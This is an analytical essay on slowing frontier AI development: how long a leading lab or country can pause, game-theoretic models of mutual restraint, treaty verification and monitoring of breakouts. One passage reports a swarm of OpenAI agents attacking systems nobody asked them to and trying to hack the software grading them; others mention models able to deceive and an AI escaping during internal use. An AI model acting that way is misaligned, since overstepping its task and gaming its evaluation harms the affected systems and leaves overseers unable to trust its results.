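A leader can also use its head start to slow down and work on making its AI safe. Amodei argues in the September essay that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models could hardly deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers had little to study. Current models can do both. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment. A leader can take that long without losing its place only if its rivals need at least as long to overtake it.

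### How long a leader can stop

A leader can spend as long on safety as the follower needs to catch up, which can be longer than the lead itself. In Gan's baseline, a leader six months ahead can stop for 12 months, because the follower gets about 81% of its progress by copying and slows down as less remains to copy.

A follower that does more of its own research leaves the leader less time. Gan varies how much the follower borrows while keeping it six months behind:

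| Share of the follower's progress that is borrowed | Speed of its own research, compared with the leader's | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months |
| None | 71% | 6.0 months |
| None | 100% | 4.4 months |

The follower in the last row has as much computing power as the leader. It catches up in less than six months because it has more computing power now than the leader had when making the same progress.

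A country can probably stop for longer than a company. China has far less computing power than the United States and copies at least some of its progress. OpenAI and Anthropic have a lot of computing power and do their own research, so they are closer to the bottom of the table. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI would keep most of its speed.

### Slowing down without stopping

A leader can also keep working at a lower speed. In Gan's Proposition 2, the leader advances by a fixed amount, v, each month, and the follower by a (its own research) plus d × G (what it copies), as in the simple model of catching up:

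monthly change in the gap = v − a − d × G

The gap settles at (v − a) / d. The follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, but it eventually passes a slower leader unless that leader reaches the end of the takeoff period first.

With a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12, the follower's own research supplies about 20% of the pace that both sides kept before the slowdown. The formula then gives:

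| Leader's speed, compared with its old pace | Eventual lead, in months of progress at the old pace | How long the leader could then halt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 | 12 months |
| 50% | 2.2 | 6.8 months |
| 25% | 0.4 | 1.6 months |
| 10% | The follower overtakes after 16 months | |
| 0% | The follower overtakes after 12 months | |

A leader that slows to half speed stays ahead indefinitely, but it loses nearly half of the time it could later pause before rivals catch up. At a quarter speed, it stays ahead but has almost no time to pause.

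In Gan's fuller model, this threshold is a share of computing power. Research speed rises only with the square root of computing power, so the leader can match the follower's 13% with 1.7% of its usual research computing power. Research normally uses half of the leader's computing power, so the threshold is about 0.86% of the leader's total.

If American labs had no foreign rival, the common rule that would suit them best would be to use 0.06% of their computing power for capability research. That is well below this floor, and at that level a foreign follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months. At 0.85%, the leader completes the takeoff period in month 47, just as the follower catches up.

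The floor is this low because Gan's follower is weak. By the same formula, the floor rises to about 9% against a follower whose own research runs at 42% of the leader's speed, and to 25% against one that keeps pace without borrowing. Gan's 13% comes from an assumed catch-up time of 12 months, so governments should not treat 0.86% as a safe minimum.

### Rules that slow the leader too late

Staying ahead doesn't make the world much safer if the follower is still racing. Gan compares several policies for the leading country, counting catastrophes that start in either country:

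| What the leading country does | Global probability of catastrophe | Percentage points that come from the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13 |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research computing power to safety | 29% | 10 |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all computing power to customers | 71% | 18 |
| Keeps capability research at 5% of computing power and safety at 25% | 41% | 31 |
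| Keeps capability research at 0.85% and safety at its usual 5% | 72% | 59 |
| Slows down whenever the monthly hazard would exceed a ceiling | 97% | 47 |
| Lets researchers use only older AI models | 87% | 36 |

The two pauses are equally long, so most of the benefit comes from the safety research. The last two policies leave the world in more danger than a full-speed race. If Gan ignores the follower, both appear to help, cutting the leader's own risk from 75% to 65% and 68%. But they slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff period, when the models are most capable and each month is most dangerous. The follower then catches up, having learned about safety only half as fast, and two very dangerous programmes run at once. A fixed share of computing power instead spreads the delay over the whole period.

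These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends as soon as one country completes the takeoff, for example because it then protects everyone against the other's AI. If the follower completes the takeoff too, the chance of catastrophe is 94% with the 12-month pause and 99% without any pause. The figure with the pause falls to 62% if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, and to 47% if the follower instead adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A leader that pauses therefore has good reason to let its safety findings spread, even while it guards its other research.

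The results also depend on the assumption that takeoff lasts 18 months. If it lasts 36, the best pause starts in month 15 and leaves a 49% risk.

### What the companies have done

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. Pacing means deliberately developing AI more slowly so that safety work and institutions can keep up. The signatories did not ask their own employers to slow down first. The statement describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and one signatory, Shengjia Zhao, commented that pacing works only if countries do it together.

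Amodei endorsed the idea in September for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the software that was grading them. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and has since begun working with some.

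The November essay revealed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the news on November 30. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage that dates the delay from November to January and gives its main purpose as better alignment and better security for the model's weights. The passage calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

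A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause announced so publicly. Readers can't tell from the announcement alone whether the pause was real, but evaluators inside the company might be able to.

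Amodei still rejects a full stop, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### Why six weeks became days

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but adds that the model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

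Anthropic's six-week delay lost it much less than six weeks of progress, because it delayed a training run and kept its research going. Its staff can keep improving methods with the models they already have, and the delayed run can use whatever they find. If, for illustration, the new model would have made research 6% faster, six weeks without it would lose 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress.

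Anthropic's other measure may matter more. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, it will not use that model for research on better capabilities. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran both lengths through the AI Futures Project's latest model, and Lifland gives the project's own estimates:

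| Waiting period for every new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The total delay can exceed a single wait because the wait recurs with each model. It is still well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted, because researchers keep working with a model only slightly behind the newest one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

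A waiting period is also a mild form of the rule about older models that raised global risk in Gan's simulation. That rule was probably much stricter than a 14-day wait, since at one point it left the leader with a catch-up time of only 3.9 months, compared with 9.9 in a full-speed race. But the danger would grow if the United States adopted a long wait while China raced. Capping the share of computing power used for capability research does better in Gan's model. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo of the AI Futures Project find caps only equal to or slightly better than waiting periods, and would ideally combine the two. OpenAI has instead proposed common limits on capability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover consider these useful but weaker than other ways of pacing (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

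### Burning the lead

A country can go much further and let its rival close most of the gap in exchange for time. The AI Futures Project treats this as a fallback. Lifland would prefer a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by hard negotiation over a joint slowdown. Under the fallback, which the project calls Plan B, the United States would resume research only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

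Plan B would need all the leading American labs to slow down together, because otherwise the most careful one would fall behind. The labs can't easily arrange this themselves, since, as Amodei notes, some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

The government would also have to know roughly how long China needs to catch up. If it planned a 12-month halt based on Gan's baseline, but Chinese labs borrowed only 41% of their progress, the labs would catch up after 7.6 months. To notice in time, American officials would need to follow Chinese research closely, including models that Chinese labs hadn't released. They would also be wise to keep some of the lead in reserve, since a leader that halts for the full catch-up time would have no lead left if it found a new safety problem on the last day.

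Chip controls and better security could extend the time available. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the longest possible pause from 12 months to 15.2 and cuts the global probability of catastrophe after that pause from 29% to 18%. Those are large gains if a year of safety research achieves as much as Gan assumes. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead could provide, and therefore regards an international agreement as probably necessary.

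### Whether the lead would go to safety

A developer must build a lead before it can spend it on safety, and until then its behaviour looks just like racing. Vitalik Buterin makes this objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to the writer Scott Alexander. In Buterin's summary of Alexander's "plan C", companies that care about alignment race ahead and widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause together to make one system safe, then release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

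Buterin argues that racing for a lead to spend on safety amounts, in practice, to the same thing as an openly nationalist plan to win. Both plans give people who believe they are the good side a reason to accelerate, and nearly everyone believes that. A Chinese lab that reasoned the same way would race too, and it couldn't tell whether an American lead was meant for safety or domination.

The plan also requires a company to stop when its lead is worth most. Its investors would want it to continue, and its staff might disagree about whether the critical point had arrived. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself.

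Anthropic's strategy, the "race to the top", is to show that careful practices are possible, so that competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing others into a race to superintelligence along with the race to the top. Since Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second place, Mowshowitz thinks the added benefit of leading doesn't justify the extra speed.

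A company could avoid much of this by pausing now and seeing who follows. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which one lab stops its capability research, defines the pause in terms that suit its own teams, and moves people to alignment and product work. If the pause doesn't lead others to stop, the lab resumes its research. Irving doesn't think it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing, which companies rarely do.

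The lab that goes first would face some of the same ambiguity and would have to decide quickly whether to resume. By Gan's equations, a lab three months ahead of a rival with equal computing power could stop for about two and a half months before the rival caught up.

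## When two rivals would each choose to slow down

A lab that pauses first needs its rivals to follow before they overtake it. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take this exchange as a sign that each company would slow down if the others did. If so, the companies might hold back without any enforcement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists work out when two profit-seeking firms would hold back in this way.

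### A race against a rising safety threshold

Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability, A, is the total of its past development. Safety research and institutions can cope with AI up to a certain capability, the safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm exceeds it, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good.

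Until then, firm 1 earns profit at the rate

profit = e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

where α measures how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β how strongly its rival's capability lowers it. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that gains 0.1 of capability raises its own profit by about 22% and cuts its rival's by about 10%. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally.

Racing means developing at speed 1, and pacing means developing at speed g, in step with the threshold. The danger may grow as the leader gets further above the threshold, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* summarises it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make an endless race from the threshold worth the same to a firm as one with the varying danger. The size of this effective hazard determines which behaviour is stable, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing course alone.

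| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour | With α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1.0 |

Both cutoffs depend on how the profit from speed compares with the danger it adds. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains an extra 1 − g of capability per unit of time, so each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is below this amount, both firms are better off racing together than pacing together, so they have no cooperation problem, even if people outside the firms might want them to slow down.

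The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race no matter what. If the firm slows down, it loses (1 − g)α of profit growth. The damage from its rival's progress doesn't affect the choice, because the firm suffers it either way. When the hazard is higher than (1 − g)α, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

### The same facts, two outcomes

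The worked case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* uses the values in the last column, a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, which is in the middle region. One firm is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1, and it can either keep racing or pace until its rival catches up. The values below are the leader's discounted future profits, per unit of its starting profit. The third value follows from the paper's formulas.

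| What the firms do | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| Both race throughout | 0.3448 |
| The leader slows down, but the rival races on after drawing level, and so both race | 0.3396 |
| The leader slows down, and both pace once they are level | 0.370 |

If the rival always races, the leader loses 1.5% by slowing down, so it races too. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the leader gains about 7% by slowing down. The technology, danger and profits are the same in both cases, so the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. By these figures, the leader should slow down if it sees more than about a 17% chance that the rival will do the same, provided it can resume racing as soon as it learns that the rival won't.

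Two firms that start level on the threshold would each get 0.4 if both pace and 0.3448 if both race. They can still end up racing if each expects the other to. A threat that both will race from then on if either ever speeds up can keep them pacing. The threat is credible in the middle region because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

In Gan's model of racing labs, by contrast, a voluntary pledge to slow down would fail because each lab would gain by speeding up again and its rivals couldn't react. Firms can sustain a slowdown without outside enforcement only if they watch each other and respond.

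A public commitment might change what rivals expect, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence does little to achieve this. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026, committing to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it has no penalties and doesn't address how fast the companies develop AI.

Faster safety research would help more directly, because it lowers both cutoffs. If the hazard stayed at 0.9 and g rose from 0.5 to just above 0.55, an all-out race would no longer be stable.

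Restraint also has to begin early. Firms already far above the threshold would have to wait a long time for safety research to catch up, and during the wait they would not grow and would still be in danger. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two equally capable firms would rather keep racing if the wait exceeded about 0.12 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. If frontier AI is already far ahead of safety research, this model gives little reason to expect firms to stop racing out of self-interest.

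The example is not calibrated to AI. If a firm discounted the future at 10% a year, the same proportions would give a hazard of only 3% a year.

### Hidden models

In the analysis so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also includes a version in which firms' internal models are hidden and rivals see them only after a fixed lag, L. By the time a firm notices that its rival has broken a joint slowdown, the rival has a lead of L(1 − g). Racing can't close that lead because both firms now move at full speed.

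Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, and above the upper cutoff it can survive any lag. In the middle region it survives only up to a maximum. With a constant hazard and the other values from the worked case, the formulas give:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |

At the longest detection lag for a hazard of 0.9, a firm that cheats builds a lead of 0.30 and then earns 36% more than it would in a level race. Rivals must be able to detect a breach sooner when the technology is less dangerous. Outside evaluators working within each company could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release.

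This version also assumes that an AI model is harmless until its developer deploys it. If an AI escaped while a company was using it internally, the company's secrecy would have hidden a danger as well as a lead.

Faster detection can backfire when firms distrust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and it suspects that its rival may be of a kind that never stops at all. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in which the outcome depends on how long news of a stop takes to arrive. For a firm that sees about an 8% chance that its rival is reasonable, the results are:

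| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Result |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 units of time | Stopping together at once is stable, but so is racing until disaster |
| About 0.56 to 2.3 units | Only racing until disaster is stable |
| Less than about 0.56 units | Racing forever is no longer stable, because stopping first pays |

In the middle row, each firm learns what the other is doing quickly enough to prefer waiting for proof that the other has stopped, but too slowly to risk stopping first. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore eliminate a fragile chance that both would stop.

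### What rivals learn about each other

Monitoring also reveals how close the race is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model in which teams trade safety for speed. Two states compete, and the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. The parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, determines how much better performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 6, a state that is level with its rival raises its chance from 50% to 65% by cutting its precautions by a tenth of the full level.

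When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and cut their precautions if they are close. In the main illustration, where enmity is high, states are safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own if m is below about 6, and less safe if m is above that. Rivals are at least as safe when neither knows even its own capability as when each knows only its own.

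Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their production of intercontinental missiles, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had only four. But it still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, which fits poorly with the idea that states relax once they know they are far ahead.

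Diffusion narrows the gap between rivals, so more openness about AI capabilities would often reveal a close race. The states in this model choose their precautions once and can't react to each other's choices. The danger of openness in this model is therefore most relevant when rivals learn about each other's capabilities but have no understanding with each other about restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can use the same information to punish a rival that breaches such an understanding.

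### What copying would change

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* does not model diffusion. Each firm's capability comes entirely from its own development, so a follower gains nothing from the leader's work. Any claim about how copying would change the results is therefore an inference.

Faster copying should not change the lower cutoff. A firm that abandons pacing to race earns at least as much as it would in a level race, even if its rival copies every advance immediately. So if both firms prefer a level race to pacing, copying can't make them slow down.

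In the middle region, copying should make cheating less attractive, because the lead from a secret sprint would fade. If the rival could copy the whole lead as soon as it noticed the sprint, the longest lag at which pacing can hold would rise from 0.61 to about 1.06, with a hazard of 0.9 and everything else unchanged.

But everything else would probably change. A firm that can copy its rival benefits from the rival's risk-taking, and it shares the danger whether or not it takes risks itself. It might prefer to let a cheat continue and copy the results, which would weaken the threat of retaliation that sustains the slowdown. If it did retaliate by racing, the cheat could copy its advances in turn. A leader that slowed down would also lose its lead sooner. In the worked case, the rival needs 0.2 units of time to draw level, and copying would shorten that time. Whether diffusion makes restraint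 easier overall depends on which of these effects is larger, and the model can't be used to determine that.

Two related studies suggest other ways copying could affect the choice to slow down. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Copying would help it catch up sooner. *The IAEA Solution* describes a self-enforcing pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The leader would have less to offer if the follower could already copy those discoveries.

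Gan's model of two countries includes copying. If both countries pause for 12 months and continue their safety research, the global probability of catastrophe is 27%, only slightly lower than the 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months. The larger benefit of a joint pause is that it can last longer without either country overtaking the other. If the joint pause lasts 36 months, the probability is 2.3%, assuming both countries comply and the danger ends when the first of them completes the takeoff.

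### More rivals and disputed danger

Self-enforcing restraint is easiest with two rivals, and the spread of AI capabilities adds more of them. *Racing to Ruin* argues that firms will stop at a definite point, but the argument extends to larger groups only if every firm sees immediately when another stops. In Gan's model of racing labs, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the commercial prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab has without it, where N is the number of labs. They speed up if it is worth less. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times what each lab has without it, and with four, more than eight times. The University of Chicago's account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives a more hopeful result, that competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to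 more caution.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that the firms know how dangerous the technology is and agree about it, which isn't true of real developers. If one firm put the hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.4, the second would want to race even if it trusted the first completely.

Finally, the model assumes that both firms lose everything in a disaster, so they share an interest in avoiding one. That assumption may fit a loss of control over AI, but it fits a cyberattack by criminals much less well, since the developer might stay in business while other people bore the damage. The model also assumes that the firms count only their own lost profits. If they cared about wider harm, they would slow down in more cases.

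Governments have more reason to count that harm, but they may not count it equally. Roussel and colleagues describe a case they call Trust, in which two states both prefer a joint pause to a joint race but each fears that the other will race. In another, Subversion, the leading state fears catastrophe enough to pause, while the state behind it sees a chance to overtake and races. Reassurance could solve Trust but not Subversion, because there the state behind would race even if it were certain that the leader would pause.

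## What an agreement must verify, and how long it can hold

Even if two governments both want a joint pause, each still needs to know whether the other is keeping to it. Firms in a self-enforcing slowdown only have to watch each other and speed up if a rival does, but two states that stop AI research for years need an agreement that limits what each may do, provides a way to check compliance, and sets out a response to cheating.

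Most proposals would limit capability research but let companies keep serving customers and studying safety. All three activities use the same chips, so inspectors have to learn what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. They also have to find small sites. In Gan's two-country model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a country that hid a tenth of its research chips could still work at about a third of its usual speed. It could also keep copying from the leader's frozen models. By Gan's simple formula, a follower six months behind would catch up this way in about 20 months, or 12 if it cheated with all its chips.

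A breakout is a secret advance by one party, and the response window is the time the other party has to detect and answer it before it becomes decisive. Gan uses a game to work out how long that window has to be.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Both countries first agree to pay for monitoring, and then each chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. If monitors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own research and the two race openly. Otherwise the breakout succeeds. Gan's example gives each country these values, before the cost of monitoring:

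| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.6 |

The values are illustrative. They combine the cost of development, the value of controlling AI afterwards, and a chance of catastrophe set at 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance.

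A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if monitors catch it, while complying is worth 2.5. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. If monitors would make m findings a month on average, they catch a breakout within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). That reaches 32% when

m = 0.383 / w.

With a 12-month window, a detection rate of 0.032 a month is enough to deter cheating. At that rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to notice a breakout, but the chance that they notice early makes cheating not worth the risk.

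In the example, monitoring that produces m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. At that rate, the first formula gives a response window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout lowers each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

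In this game, deterrence means only that a country would not gain on average from cheating. At the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring at the start, which is more than three times the most that either country would accept. A government that can't tolerate even one successful breakout would want much stronger checks than deterrence requires.

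### Why the agreement runs out

During the pause both countries freeze their models but keep buying chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore begins with more chips and crosses the same gap faster.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
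|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so after 24 months both countries would refuse to pay. Cooperation fails at month 18.9, when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, even though the leader is as far ahead as on the first day.

If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough and the agreement holds through month 31.8 of a planned 36. By then the scheduled restart is too close for a breakout to succeed first, so the game stops applying and the agreement doesn't break down. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never sign. The last workable date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart its research or computing power doubles every three months instead of six.

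If computing power didn't grow, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months, so a shrinking catch-up time wouldn't end the agreement. A cap on new chips would therefore make a pause last longer. Without a cap, the deadline for detecting a breakout has to get shorter as the pause goes on. A treaty that required monitors to expose any breakout within a year would be adequate at the start. But a breakout begun in month 12 would succeed in 8.61 months, so monitors who found it after ten months would be too late even though they had met the deadline.

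The countries can also make cooperation worth more. If the follower verifiably does as much safety research as the leader, a joint pause is less dangerous and cheating is less tempting. In Gan's illustration, this shortens the necessary window to 5.44 months and extends the agreement to month 25.5.

The 18.9-month figure depends heavily on the assumed danger, so it is not a forecast. The chance of catastrophe in a race is 40% in the game but 80% in Gan's simulation of the same race. With the simulated risks, a leader that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather let its rival win than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. If full-speed development by one country carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the agreement fails almost immediately,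 or at month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. The direction of the effect is much better supported than the date, because it requires only that computing power grows while costs and benefits stay fixed.

The game also treats the moment when the follower overtakes the leader as decisive, although in Gan's simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. It assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm and that monitoring costs only money, whereas real inspectors might learn things that help their own country copy a rival's models or attack its data centres. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness it needs can threaten security.

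### Less time between close rivals

Diffusion brings rivals closer in capability. This gives them similar reasons to want a pause, but it also leaves each less time to respond if the other cheats.

Gan's main example assumes that each country would have an even chance of being in control after a race. If the leader's chance is 60% instead, the follower gains less from pausing and more from cheating, and the agreement lasts only until month 2.9. If the leader's chance is 45%, it lasts until month 25.7. The agreement therefore lasts longer when the follower has a better chance of winning an open race.

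The effect of time works against this. The next table keeps the follower six months behind and changes how it keeps up:

| Share of the follower's progress that is borrowed | Catch-up time at the start, in months | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 | Never |
| None, with as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 | Never |

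A follower that depends on copying is the easiest to hold to an agreement, because it has little research of its own to cheat with. Deterring an equally equipped rival six months behind takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would allow an agreement with that rival to begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

If the two countries are exactly level, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead at once, so an agreement can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. How long it holds depends on the size of a decisive lead, measured here by how many months that much progress now takes at full speed. If a decisive lead is nine months, the agreement holds until month 5.7, and if it is 12 months, until month 12.4. If six months is enough, the agreement never holds.

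Some people defend racing because a lead of a few months could be decisive. That possibility is also the main reason a pause between near equals would be hard to keep. An agreement can therefore work only if small leads don't decide much or monitoring is very good.

### Plan A and open research

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's summary of the terms, they agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its computing power. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies may train models only in audited clusters.

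Plan A also makes AI research public so that nobody can build a secret lead. This resembles the full sharing that, in theory, removes a lab's reason to race.

A commenter under the announcement objected that open research might spread what the inspections are meant to control. If somebody published an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, auditing giant data centres would no longer help. The commenter proposed letting only researchers with security clearances see advanced work, and permanently posting Chinese officials and researchers in American labs and vice versa.

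Another commenter replied that both governments would then know the efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. Others pointed out that Plan A tries to slow the search for better algorithms, and that most progress in that search has depended on large amounts of computing power. One of the plan's authors was open to stricter secrecy if governments would support it, but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

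These replies show that secrecy has its own dangers, but they don't answer the objection if a breakthrough needs little computing power, because governments can't withdraw an idea that thousands of people have read. Plan A is therefore more likely to work if progress continues to need huge clusters, which governments can shut down.

Plan A also allows a great deal of new computing power, which shortens the response window in Gan's game. If computing power doubles every six months, it grows about a thousandfold over a five-year pause. By Gan's formula for evenly matched rivals, monitoring would have to cost about a seventh as much as in the baseline to keep them in the pause for five years, even if a breakout is decisive only when it completes the whole takeoff period. This estimate is rough because Gan's pause begins at a lower level of AI capability than Plan A's. One commenter on the plan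 would rather restrict the supply of computing power and let algorithms improve, and thinks that could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

### A treaty that limits training

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, want a stricter limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains their draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, far fewer than frontier models already use, and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

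The treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. The American export rule of November 2026, by comparison, starts at roughly 760 H100s. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to check. Members could respond to violations with measures ranging from sanctions to cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, armed force.

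A fixed limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. If each year's methods needed a third of the computing power of the year before, a training run of 10^24 operations in five years' time could match one about 240 times larger today. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would therefore let a technical body change the thresholds and would ban research that undermines them. The research ban is the hardest part to verify, since people can work on an idea without a data centre. Scher and colleagues also accept that governments don't yet have the political will to sign such a treaty.

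### Sabotage instead of a signature

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of restraint that needs no treaty. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

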